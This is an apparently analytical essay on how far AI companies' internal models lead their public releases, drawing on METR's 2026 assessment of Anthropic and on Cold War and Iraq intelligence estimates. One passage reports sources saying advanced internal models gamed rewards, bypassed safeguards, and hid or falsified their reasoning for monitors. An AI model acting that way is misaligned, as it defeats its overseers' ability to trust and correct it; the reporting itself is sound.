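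Some of METR's new tasks depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When every public model fails at a task, outsiders have no trend to extrapolate, so the first internal model that succeeds could take them completely by surprise.

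### Dating the lead afterwards

Researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones by choosing a series of scores on a benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and recording when each kind of model first reached each score. This avoids fitting a trend. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, so the open models were 4.3 months behind at those scores.

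In 2026 researchers applied this first-crossing method to 17 benchmarks and obtained about 110 such intervals. Open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are not available to developers. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Epoch AI's average of four months since January is at the low end of these results.

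The difference between public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers of open models train on published test questions or very similar ones. Testing problems may also explain part of the difference. Testers often keep private questions secret by running open models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores. The researchers suspect that the lag is even longer for real work than on private benchmarks.

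The same method can measure a company's internal lead by comparing its unreleased models with its released ones, instead of closed models with open ones. Anthropic's unreleased August model scored 175.8 on the AECI, and Opus 5.5 passed that score in September, so the lead lasted about a month. Measured by loss, it lasted three months, because no released Claude model got below 0.238 until Fable 5.2 in November. The unreleased September model scored 181.8 on the AECI, which no public model in Anthropic's figures had reached by 4 December, so that lead had lasted at least two months and had not ended.

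First crossings can therefore measure an internal lead only after public models have caught up, and only if outsiders know when the internal model reached the score. The one-month lead that began in August ended in September, but nobody outside Anthropic could have calculated it until Kaplan published his charts in December.

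## Will the gap grow or shrink?

The capability gap can grow because companies wait longer before releasing their models or because they make more progress in each month of waiting. Under the H/T relation, a company's average lead over its own releases equals its monthly progress multiplied by its release delay, so doubling either one doubles the gap.

If a company's models improve by 15.5 points a year, Anthropic's pace on its own index before late 2025, and each model waits two months for release, the gap averages 2.6 points. If progress speeds up to 1.9 times the old rate and the delay stays at two months, the gap grows by the same factor, to 4.9 points. To keep the gap at 2.6 points, the company would have to cut its delay to about 32 days.

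### How much faster is Anthropic's progress?

The figure of 1.9 comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa notes that the evaluators neither asked to try the unreleased models nor received access to them.

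Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those that a program or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate. On the AECI alone, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

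That interval understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed other parts of the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The assumption about difficulty matters because the difficulty of the tests is calculated from the same scores used to rate the models. A model that moves from one of the hardest tests to the next has gained much more if those tests are far apart in difficulty than if they are close together.

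Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The lower figure deserves some weight in estimating the gap between the whole industry and the public, since customers can choose any company's models.

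METR also warns that Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025. If its normal rate was 20 points a year instead of 15.5, a current rate of 29.5 would be only 1.5 times normal. A two-month delay would still leave the public 4.9 points behind, because the size of today's gap depends on the current pace. The past rate matters for judging whether the gap has grown.

The table applies METR's estimates to the old rate of 15.5 points a year and gives the average gap in points.

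| Pace compared with the old rate | One-month delay | Two-month delay | Four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 1.1 times | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 1.9 times | 2.5 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 2.9 times | 3.7 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The gap is 2.6 times as large under METR's highest estimate of the pace as under its lowest, and four times as large with a four-month delay as with a one-month delay. Outsiders would therefore learn more from knowing when staff first used each model than from a more precise estimate of the pace.

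### A jump or a lasting change?

A single jump in ability widens the gap only until the public gets the stronger model, while a lasting acceleration keeps it wide. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores, taken alone, could reflect a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace of progress before and after. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single jump hard to defend. Without those internal scores, the case for a lasting acceleration would have been much weaker.

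Model 4 was the strongest of the unreleased models. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese report on METR's findings, says that Anthropic finished training it in September or October and that it scored 178.6, against 174.5 for Opus 5.5, the best public Claude model at the time. (These scores can't be compared with the December figures.) Anthropic would have needed more than three months to gain those 4.1 points at its old pace, but needs less than two months at 1.9 times that pace.

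Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on its cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

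The evidence for the 80% is loose. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight. Experiments that are quick to set up may still have to wait for the same chips, and they may all fail.

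A speed-up from AI could compound, because each internal model would help build the next before the public had either of them, whereas a speed-up from hiring would level off once the company stopped growing. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips or data, that would prevent further acceleration, although AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. If growth compounds, the gap would widen every month even if the release delay stayed constant.

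Extrapolating a trend that is only a year old is risky, but cautious forecasts have not been accurate either. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, now at METR, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic told prospective investors, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

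### How far can a reader rely on METR?

Readers can check the benchmark part of the assessment to some extent, because METR published a graph of the scores, but they can't check the 80% figure or the absence of bottlenecks in the same way. Anthropic redacted evidence including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (the gains from better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose which of its findings depended on this material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive.

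The hidden evidence probably did not change METR's estimate of the pace much, since its overall judgment of about 2 is close to the 1.9 from the published index. Releasing that evidence might not settle what caused the speed-up. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

The assessment also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could decline individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also noted that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. It's hard to tell whether these pressures would raise or lower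 the estimate, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and fast progress may please investors but alarm regulators. METR still published an unwelcome finding, reported by Chan and Huamani, that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant but doubts how far it applies to complex real-world work. The same doubt applies to the gap, since Anthropic's internal lead may have almost doubled on tasks that a computer can grade but barely changed on tasks that require judgment.

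### Reasons to release and reasons to wait

METR's measurements of the pace of progress don't show whether companies will wait longer to release their models. That depends on what a company gains and loses by waiting. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 whether companies would publicly release AI that can contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models or keep it internal. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers, such as that it would vary by company.

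| Reason | Favours | Interviews in which it came up |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over rivals | Withholding | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Withholding | 10 |
| Preventing misuse or copying | Withholding | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Release | 6 |
| Customers' expertise in other fields | Release | 4 |
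| Secrets leak anyway | Release | 3 |

The financial argument against delaying a release is that an unreleased model earns nothing from customers while rivals catch up. If a competitor will match a model in six months, a two-month delay uses up a third of the time its developer has to sell something nobody else offers. One participant, a start-up founder, thought that researchers overestimate the chance of secrecy because they forget that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires growing revenue.

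One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. A company can sell a model and still use it for research, so the value of that research is a reason to withhold the model only if customers would take up chips that the researchers need, or if rivals would use the product to catch up. A company short of chips could also charge more, so scarcity may lead to an expensive public model instead of a secret one.

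A company could also use distillation, training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate its best one and selling only the smaller model. One participant expected companies to do this because it saves computing power and stops rivals from distilling the best model. Public models would then remain less capable than internal ones even if the company released each product the day it was finished.

Competition limits the delay only while the competitors are close. Buck and Anders, who argued in May that competition had shortened delays, also expect the effect to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its research. Such a company could keep its best model for its own researchers without losing customers. Faster progress would then widen the gap both directly and by giving the company a lead secure enough to allow a longer delay.

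So far, companies don't seem to use every lead in this way. In Anthropic's December figures, its September model, Opus 5.5, scores 177.4, and OpenAI's best public model, released in November, scores 176.4. Anthropic could have stayed ahead of OpenAI's products on that index without releasing Fable 5.2 in November, but it released the model anyway. This is only one case, and Anthropic had other rivals to consider and couldn't be sure what OpenAI would release.

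Safety work can also delay releases, but whether it widens the gap depends on when it happens. If a company postpones pretraining to improve security, as Anthropic says it did with one recent model, its own staff also get the model later, so the gap doesn't widen. If it holds back a finished model while testing safeguards, staff can use the model in the meantime, and the gap widens. OpenAI's new safety requirements could slow its releases, and may widen the gap unless they also delay internal use.

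### Were the researchers right?

The interviews are a weak basis for a forecast. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, and found some of them through personal contacts and recommendations. Only seven worked at a frontier company at the time, and four others had done so before. The "half" who expected secrecy were ten people. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use, but this is a broader claim, because a company can keep more models to itself and still release some that are good at research.

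Events since then have partly contradicted the ten interviewees. If METR is right that AI causes most of Anthropic's acceleration, the company's models already meet the study's definition, and Anthropic has released several of them, including Fable 5, whose safeguards don't cover AI research. But Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which its staff used heavily. Companies may release models that help researchers but withhold later ones that can replace researchers. The interviewees' main reasons for secrecy would apply much more strongly to a model that could do research on its own.

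### Should the best models stay inside?

By late 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, according to Mills's Axios report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some wanted to stop training new models altogether, while others believed the control problems could be fixed. One worry was that reinforcement learning makes models better at getting rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safeguards. The sources also said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

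One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. A drug company might receive candidate molecules but be unable to query the model that designed them. Buck and Anders expected companies to move towards more finished products anyway, because the profit margins are higher, and warned that outsiders would learn less about the underlying models. The gap would widen, and it would be harder to measure because outsiders could not run standard benchmarks on these models.

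Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, because the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves". Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but it helps much less if the developer can't control the model, since an internal model may have wider permissions than a public one and access to the company's systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face involved a model that only its developer could use.

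The two dangers therefore have opposite effects on the gap. If the main danger is misuse, companies have a reason to withhold finished models, which will widen the gap. If it is loss of control, they have a reason to restrict their own use of models or stop training them, which would hold back internal capabilities and narrow the gap as publicly available models caught up.

Competition makes stopping difficult. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic said it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. Competition also limits how far one company can widen the gap by withholding its models. If the leader releases nothing, and a rival three months behind releases every model after two months, the public is five months behind the leader, however long the leader keeps its models secret. The gap can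 widen beyond that only if the rival also starts to withhold its models or falls further behind.

### Evidence for each view

Some of these explanations predict different things that outsiders could observe, especially if companies publish the dates of first internal use.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Progress per month is rising | Scores climb faster from one release to the next, while the time from first internal use to release stays the same |
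| Competition keeps delays short | Delays shrink when rivals catch up and grow when one company leads clearly |
| Computing power is too scarce to share | Companies raise prices or limit customers' use, and give internal work a larger share of their chips |
| Companies withhold models for safety | The longest delays affect models with dangerous abilities, and releases follow new safeguards |
| The best models are becoming internal-only | Several generations pass without a public equivalent, and companies sell finished products in place of access to the models |

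The evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for longer delays, because METR had a long series of scores, while outsiders have an exact date of first internal use for only one model. Anthropic's unreleased model from September 2026, which scores 181.8 in the December figures, offers an early test of whether delays are growing. If no public model has reached that score by mid-January 2027, the wait will have been longer than the 15 weeks the public waited for an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

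## When did intelligence agencies overestimate concealed programmes?

Outsiders who estimate the strength of a company's internal models seldom learn how wrong they were, but intelligence agencies that estimated secret weapons programmes often did, because archives eventually opened or inspectors got in. The four overestimates below are all American, and three concern the Soviet Union. Misjudging the weapons that exist today is a different mistake from misjudging those that will exist in a few years, and the same is true of a company's best current model and next year's.

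### The bomber gap, 1955 to 1957

In April 1955, Western observers in Moscow saw ten Bisons flying in formation during rehearsals for the May Day parade. The Bison was a new four-engine jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States, and only one had appeared the year before. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), notes for a meeting of President Eisenhower's National Security Council, records the US Air Force's reasoning. If ten were in the air at once, the Air Force reasoned, at least 17 must exist, so production must have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than expected. At that pace, the Soviets would have built 247 by the end of 1957.

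In July the Soviets held an even bigger display. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that American attachés counted 28 Bisons in three groups and that the Air Force assumed about twice as many existed. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a later CIA account, the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once and were probably the entire fleet. Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

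The Soviets had built about 65 Bisons by mid-1957 and never reached 100. If the ten aircraft of April 1955 were the whole fleet, the Air Force overestimated the existing force by seven aircraft and the future force by about 150.

The forecasts grew so large because analysts multiplied several guesses together. They knew the size of the Moscow factory from German wartime photographs, but they assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster at the same rate as workers in American factories, and that the Soviets would open a second plant. They also assumed Soviet leaders wanted to attack a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers. The production figures and the supposed Soviet aims seemed to support each other, but there was little evidence for either.

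In a March 1956 National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment, the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were slower heavy bombers with propellers. They forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The analysts wrote that they couldn't be confident in these numbers and that the Soviets might decide to concentrate on missiles instead, which they did.

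Evidence including photographs from the new U-2 spy plane showed that the Soviet Union had fewer Bison bombers than the US Air Force had claimed. The Air Force had put the number at almost 100, according to the C&E Museum's *Metz, France*, which reproduces a CIA account. U-2 photographs of nine bomber bases in July 1956 showed no Bisons at any of them.

The other evidence came from numbers painted on the aircraft. The Air Force believed that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. CIA economists led by Edward Proctor looked at attachés' photographs and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed that the factory had not had time to build the missing aircraft. Each batch therefore contained five planes, and production was about half the official estimate.

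Even a small sample can be strong evidence here, although the Air Force objected that this one was too small. Suppose the photographs showed ten different aircraft, each among the first five in its batch. If batches had ten planes, each photographed plane would have had about an even chance of being in the first five, and the chance that all ten were would be about 1 in 1,000. If batches had five planes, this result would be certain. It would therefore be about 1,000 times more probable with batches of five than with batches of ten, a comparison called the likelihood ratio.

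The CIA was slower to lower its forecast of Soviet heavy bombers than its count of existing ones. In May 1957, its *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) estimated the force at 65 to 85 heavy bombers, well below the roughly 220 projected for that summer. The agency's estimators admitted that this cast doubt on their forecast of 800 by mid-1960, but preferred to wait for more evidence before revising it. In November, the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957) still forecast 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1960. Intelligence chiefs from the Army and the Joint Staff objected that even the low figure required an increase in production that nobody had seen. The Air Force wanted to add more than 300 tankers to the estimate.

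A year later the forecast for 1960 fell to between 100 and 200, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, by the president's son and aide. The Soviets never built the large fleet forecast earlier. An estimate reproduced by The Black Vault put the Soviet total at 195 heavy bombers and tankers in October 1972.

Over the same years the agencies underestimated the Soviet fleet of Badgers, medium bombers better suited to targets in Europe and Asia. In early 1956 they expected the Soviets to have 700 by mid-1959, but by mid-1957 they believed there were already about 850.

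### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and that autumn it launched the first two satellites. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special National Intelligence Estimate from December, predicted up to ten operational missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first missiles. US agencies had detected four launches from the new test range, two of which carried the satellites. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence doubted that a specific ICBM test programme had begun.

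Fred Kaplan argues that the figure of 500 came from the bomber forecasts. In his account, when the bombers failed to appear, analysts still believed the Soviets wanted a force of that size, but now expected it to consist of missiles. The December estimate "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles, which is consistent with his argument. But analysts also had a real Soviet missile to worry about, and the United States was racing to build its own.

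The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. In June, Proctor and his colleague Roland Inlow accepted his claim as fact in a paper for the CIA, even though Proctor's team had discovered the error about the bombers.

By August 1958 the agencies had counted only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the maker of an American ICBM, thought a missile needed at least 20 tests before it was ready for use. If so, the Soviets could hardly have 100 missiles in service by 1959 or 1960, as predicted. Lanphier concluded that the CIA had missed tests, but an interagency committee investigated and found nothing to support him. A panel of experts then expected 20 to 30 more tests between November 1958 and July 1959. The Soviets had carried out 15 by August 1959, and the panel concluded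 that they were working at a deliberate pace.

By spring 1960 analysts had also examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range itself. Inlow calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force replied, correctly, that the agencies hadn't looked everywhere. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, claimed that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. By that reasoning, photographs that showed no missiles were no reason to lower the estimate.

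Bird and Bird include a declassified CIA history that compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had. The table adds the September 1961 figures.

| Estimate of operational ICBM launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, majority | 140 to 200 | 250 to 350 | 350 to 450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50 to 100 | 100 to 200 | 150 to 300 |
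| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50 to 100 | 100 to 200 |
| September 1961, majority | 10 to 25 (as of September) | none given | 75 to 125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The February 1960 estimate incorrectly forecast how many missiles the Soviets would produce by mid-1961. In the June 1961 estimate, analysts were wrong about the force that already existed. They credited the Soviets with at least 12 times as many launchers as they had that month.

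The agencies overestimated mainly because they took repeated tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, as a sign that the Soviets would deploy it widely. But the SS-6 was huge, and its fuel had to be kept so cold that it could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviets put only a few into service, used the rocket to launch spacecraft, and waited for a smaller successor. Analysts could infer little about how many missiles the Soviets would build from a capable design and a long series of successful tests.

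Satellite photographs did the most to correct the error. In August 1960 the first successful CORONA satellite covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing, but his word alone wasn't enough to change the estimate. On 6 September, a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian described the June figure of 50 to 100 launchers as probably too high. Two weeks later *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a new NIE also published by the Office of the Historian, lowered it to between 10 and 25.

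By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes. A force of 160 launchers, with eight to a complex, would have needed 20 complexes. If each complex had independently had a 50% chance of being photographed, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about 2%. Finding so few was therefore strong evidence against a force that large, though it had been weak evidence when the U-2 had photographed only small parts of the country.

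The September estimate still overstated the existing force, but its forecast for mid-1963 included the true number. The same photographs confirmed that the agencies had been about right on shorter-range missiles. The Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most within range of Europe.

The Army and Navy came closest in June 1961, but this may have been partly luck, since anyone who always estimates low will eventually be right about a small programme. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force weakened the case for more American bombers and missiles. Fred Kaplan adds that the head of naval intelligence had for years refused to believe that the Soviets had even tested an atomic bomb.

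The analysts' high estimates were more reasonable than they look beside the final count. The Soviets had flown an ICBM, Soviet secrecy was extreme, and until late 1960 no one could photograph most of the country. The agencies were right that the Soviets wanted a large force, but wrong about when they would have it. By October 1972 they had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers.

### Team B, 1976

The CIA underestimated that later build-up. The agency's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that its forecasters in the 1960s failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. Critics concluded that the agency still misunderstood Soviet aims. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside experts, known as Team B, study the same secret files as the agency's analysts. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the panel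 on Soviet strategy.

The organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, so the exercise couldn't show what a neutral reader would have concluded from the files. A third team of less worried experts would have made it a better test, but nobody appointed one.

Team B's report, which the CIA has since declassified, challenged the NIEs on subjects including civil defence, mobile missiles, anti-satellite tests and the new Backfire bomber, but its main argument was about Soviet intentions. In a passage reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B accused the agencies of treating deterrence as an alternative to preparing to fight a nuclear war. Team B thought the Soviets wanted both and believed they could win such a war.

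Weapons counts can't settle whether the Soviets planned to win a war, because a growing arsenal has several possible explanations. Pavel Podvig, a researcher who studied Soviet documents, concluded that the build-up came mainly from the inertia of the military industry and the lack of any way to contain it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *the soviet missile threat* (2008) quotes his conclusion, along with his caveats that the programmes were not benign and that the Soviets sought at least parity. If Soviet factories would have kept producing missiles without a plan to win a war, the number of missiles was weak evidence of one.

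Team B expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, puts the actual number that year at 235. Team B may have been partly unlucky, because it could not have foreseen that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev would promise in 1979, during negotiations on the SALT II arms treaty, to build no more than 30 Backfires a year.

That excuse doesn't apply to Team B's reasoning about submarines, which concerned existing forces. Team B found no evidence that the Soviets had a system for detecting American submarines by means other than sound. Because the Soviets had been working on the problem for years, Team B treated this lack of evidence as a reason to think they might already have deployed a system that American intelligence had failed to notice.

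Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, later judged in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had been wrong. The chapter is part of the CIA's own history of its work on the Soviet Union, so he may have been inclined to favour his old colleagues, but the declassified records support him on the Backfire. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's forecasts from 1974 to 1986 had also overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their long-range nuclear forces. Team B was right that the CIA's forecasts needed checking, but its alternative estimates would have made the error larger.

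### Iraq, 2002

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq was wrong mainly about what existed at the time. US intelligence agencies wrote it in under three weeks, after senators asked for an estimate before they voted on whether to authorise war. The agencies concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and probably between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it made in the previous year. They also believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it.

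After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country and interviewed captured officials. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no sign of recent biological weapons production. The war prevented a direct test of the nuclear forecast, but the forecast depended on a programme that Iraq was not running.

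The strongest physical evidence for that programme was a shipment of aluminium tubes. Iraq had tried to buy up to 60,000 of them, and the CIA learned of the order in 2001. Its analysts believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind that can fuel a bomb. They pointed to the very strong alloy, the precise specifications and Iraq's efforts to keep the purchase secret.

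The government's own centrifuge experts, at the Department of Energy, disagreed. The tubes had the same diameter, length and alloy as those Iraq already used for artillery rockets, and their walls were much thicker than a centrifuge needed. The features that impressed the CIA were therefore about as likely if Iraq wanted rockets as if it wanted centrifuges, so they were weak evidence of a centrifuge programme. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had returned to Iraq, reported that it had found no evidence of any use except rockets. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

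The Department of Energy nevertheless accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, citing other evidence. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. A reader who counted agencies would have seen broad agreement on the conclusion, although the most qualified experts had rejected the main evidence for it.

Most of the evidence on biological weapons came from one man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had worked on truck-mounted laboratories that could make germs for weapons. The Germans passed on their notes but would not let the CIA question him. American military intelligence turned the notes into almost 100 reports, which made a single account look like a large body of evidence.

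Some analysts thought other sources confirmed Curveball's story. American military intelligence had identified one of those sources as a fabricator in May 2002, but the warning did not reach the people writing the NIE. After the war, investigators found that Curveball had lost his job years before some of the events he claimed to have seen. The CIA first interviewed him in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he admitted publicly that he had lied.

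The chemical estimate involved a subtler mistake. American satellites had begun to photograph the sites more often, so analysts saw more tanker trucks of a kind they associated with chemical weapons. They took this to mean that Iraq was moving and producing more of the weapons. If a truck is present one day in five, ten photographs will show it about twice and 30 will show it about six times, although nothing on the ground has changed.

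In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the major judgments in the agencies' estimate of Iraq's weapons were either overstated or not supported by the evidence. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about those weapons. The estimate was roughly right about missiles, some of which exceeded the range that the United Nations allowed.

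The commission found no evidence that White House pressure, which many people blamed for the error, had changed the analysts' conclusions. It did accept that the atmosphere before the war discouraged doubt. It did not examine how politicians had used the intelligence, including what they told the public.

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis offers the most serious defence of the analysts. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, and it could not prove that it had destroyed its stocks. Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think he might still be dangerous. Jervis argues that careful analysts would still have concluded that Iraq probably had active programmes, but with much less confidence. That judgment would also have been wrong, but readers would have known how much of the case depended on a source whom the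 CIA had never questioned.

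## When did intelligence agencies underestimate concealed programmes?

American intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme in the years up to 1991, although they later overestimated its weapons in 2002. They also underestimated the first Soviet atomic programme and Soviet biological weapons. All three programmes were secret. Forecasters underestimated the Soviet missile build-up of the 1960s too, even though satellites could photograph the silos.

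### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier, American analysts had repeated their forecast that the first Soviet bomb would most probably be ready in mid-1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their earliest forecast had been closer.

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible date | Most probable date |
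|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

In July 1948, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could test its first atomic bomb by mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably would by mid-1953. The test took place in August 1949. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, later told Congress that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly fair for the earliest date, which was ten months late, but the most probable date was almost four years late.

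The analysts, mostly nuclear physicists and engineers, had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but by March 1948 the CIA's field officers reported that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. The analysts relied instead on the supply of uranium, which seemed measurable. The United States controlled almost all known high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2%. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment. The analysts concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviets had too little uranium for a large programme. They had no direct evidence of the deposits the Soviets were already mining in the Urals.

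Analysts did have indirect evidence. Early in 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for that much was making uranium metal, and shipping papers later showed that three rail cars of calcium had left for a uranium plant near Moscow. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. But surveys had led them to believe that Soviet reserves held only 2,200 tons, which would run out in about three years at that rate. They gave the surveys more weight than the calcium shipments and concluded that the programme was going badly.

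A year later they raised their estimate of Soviet uranium. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), Hillenkoetter told President Truman that the Soviets could therefore build more bombs by 1955, but he kept the date of the first one at mid-1953. If they expected a late bomb because the Soviets were short of uranium, the higher estimate should have brought the date forward.

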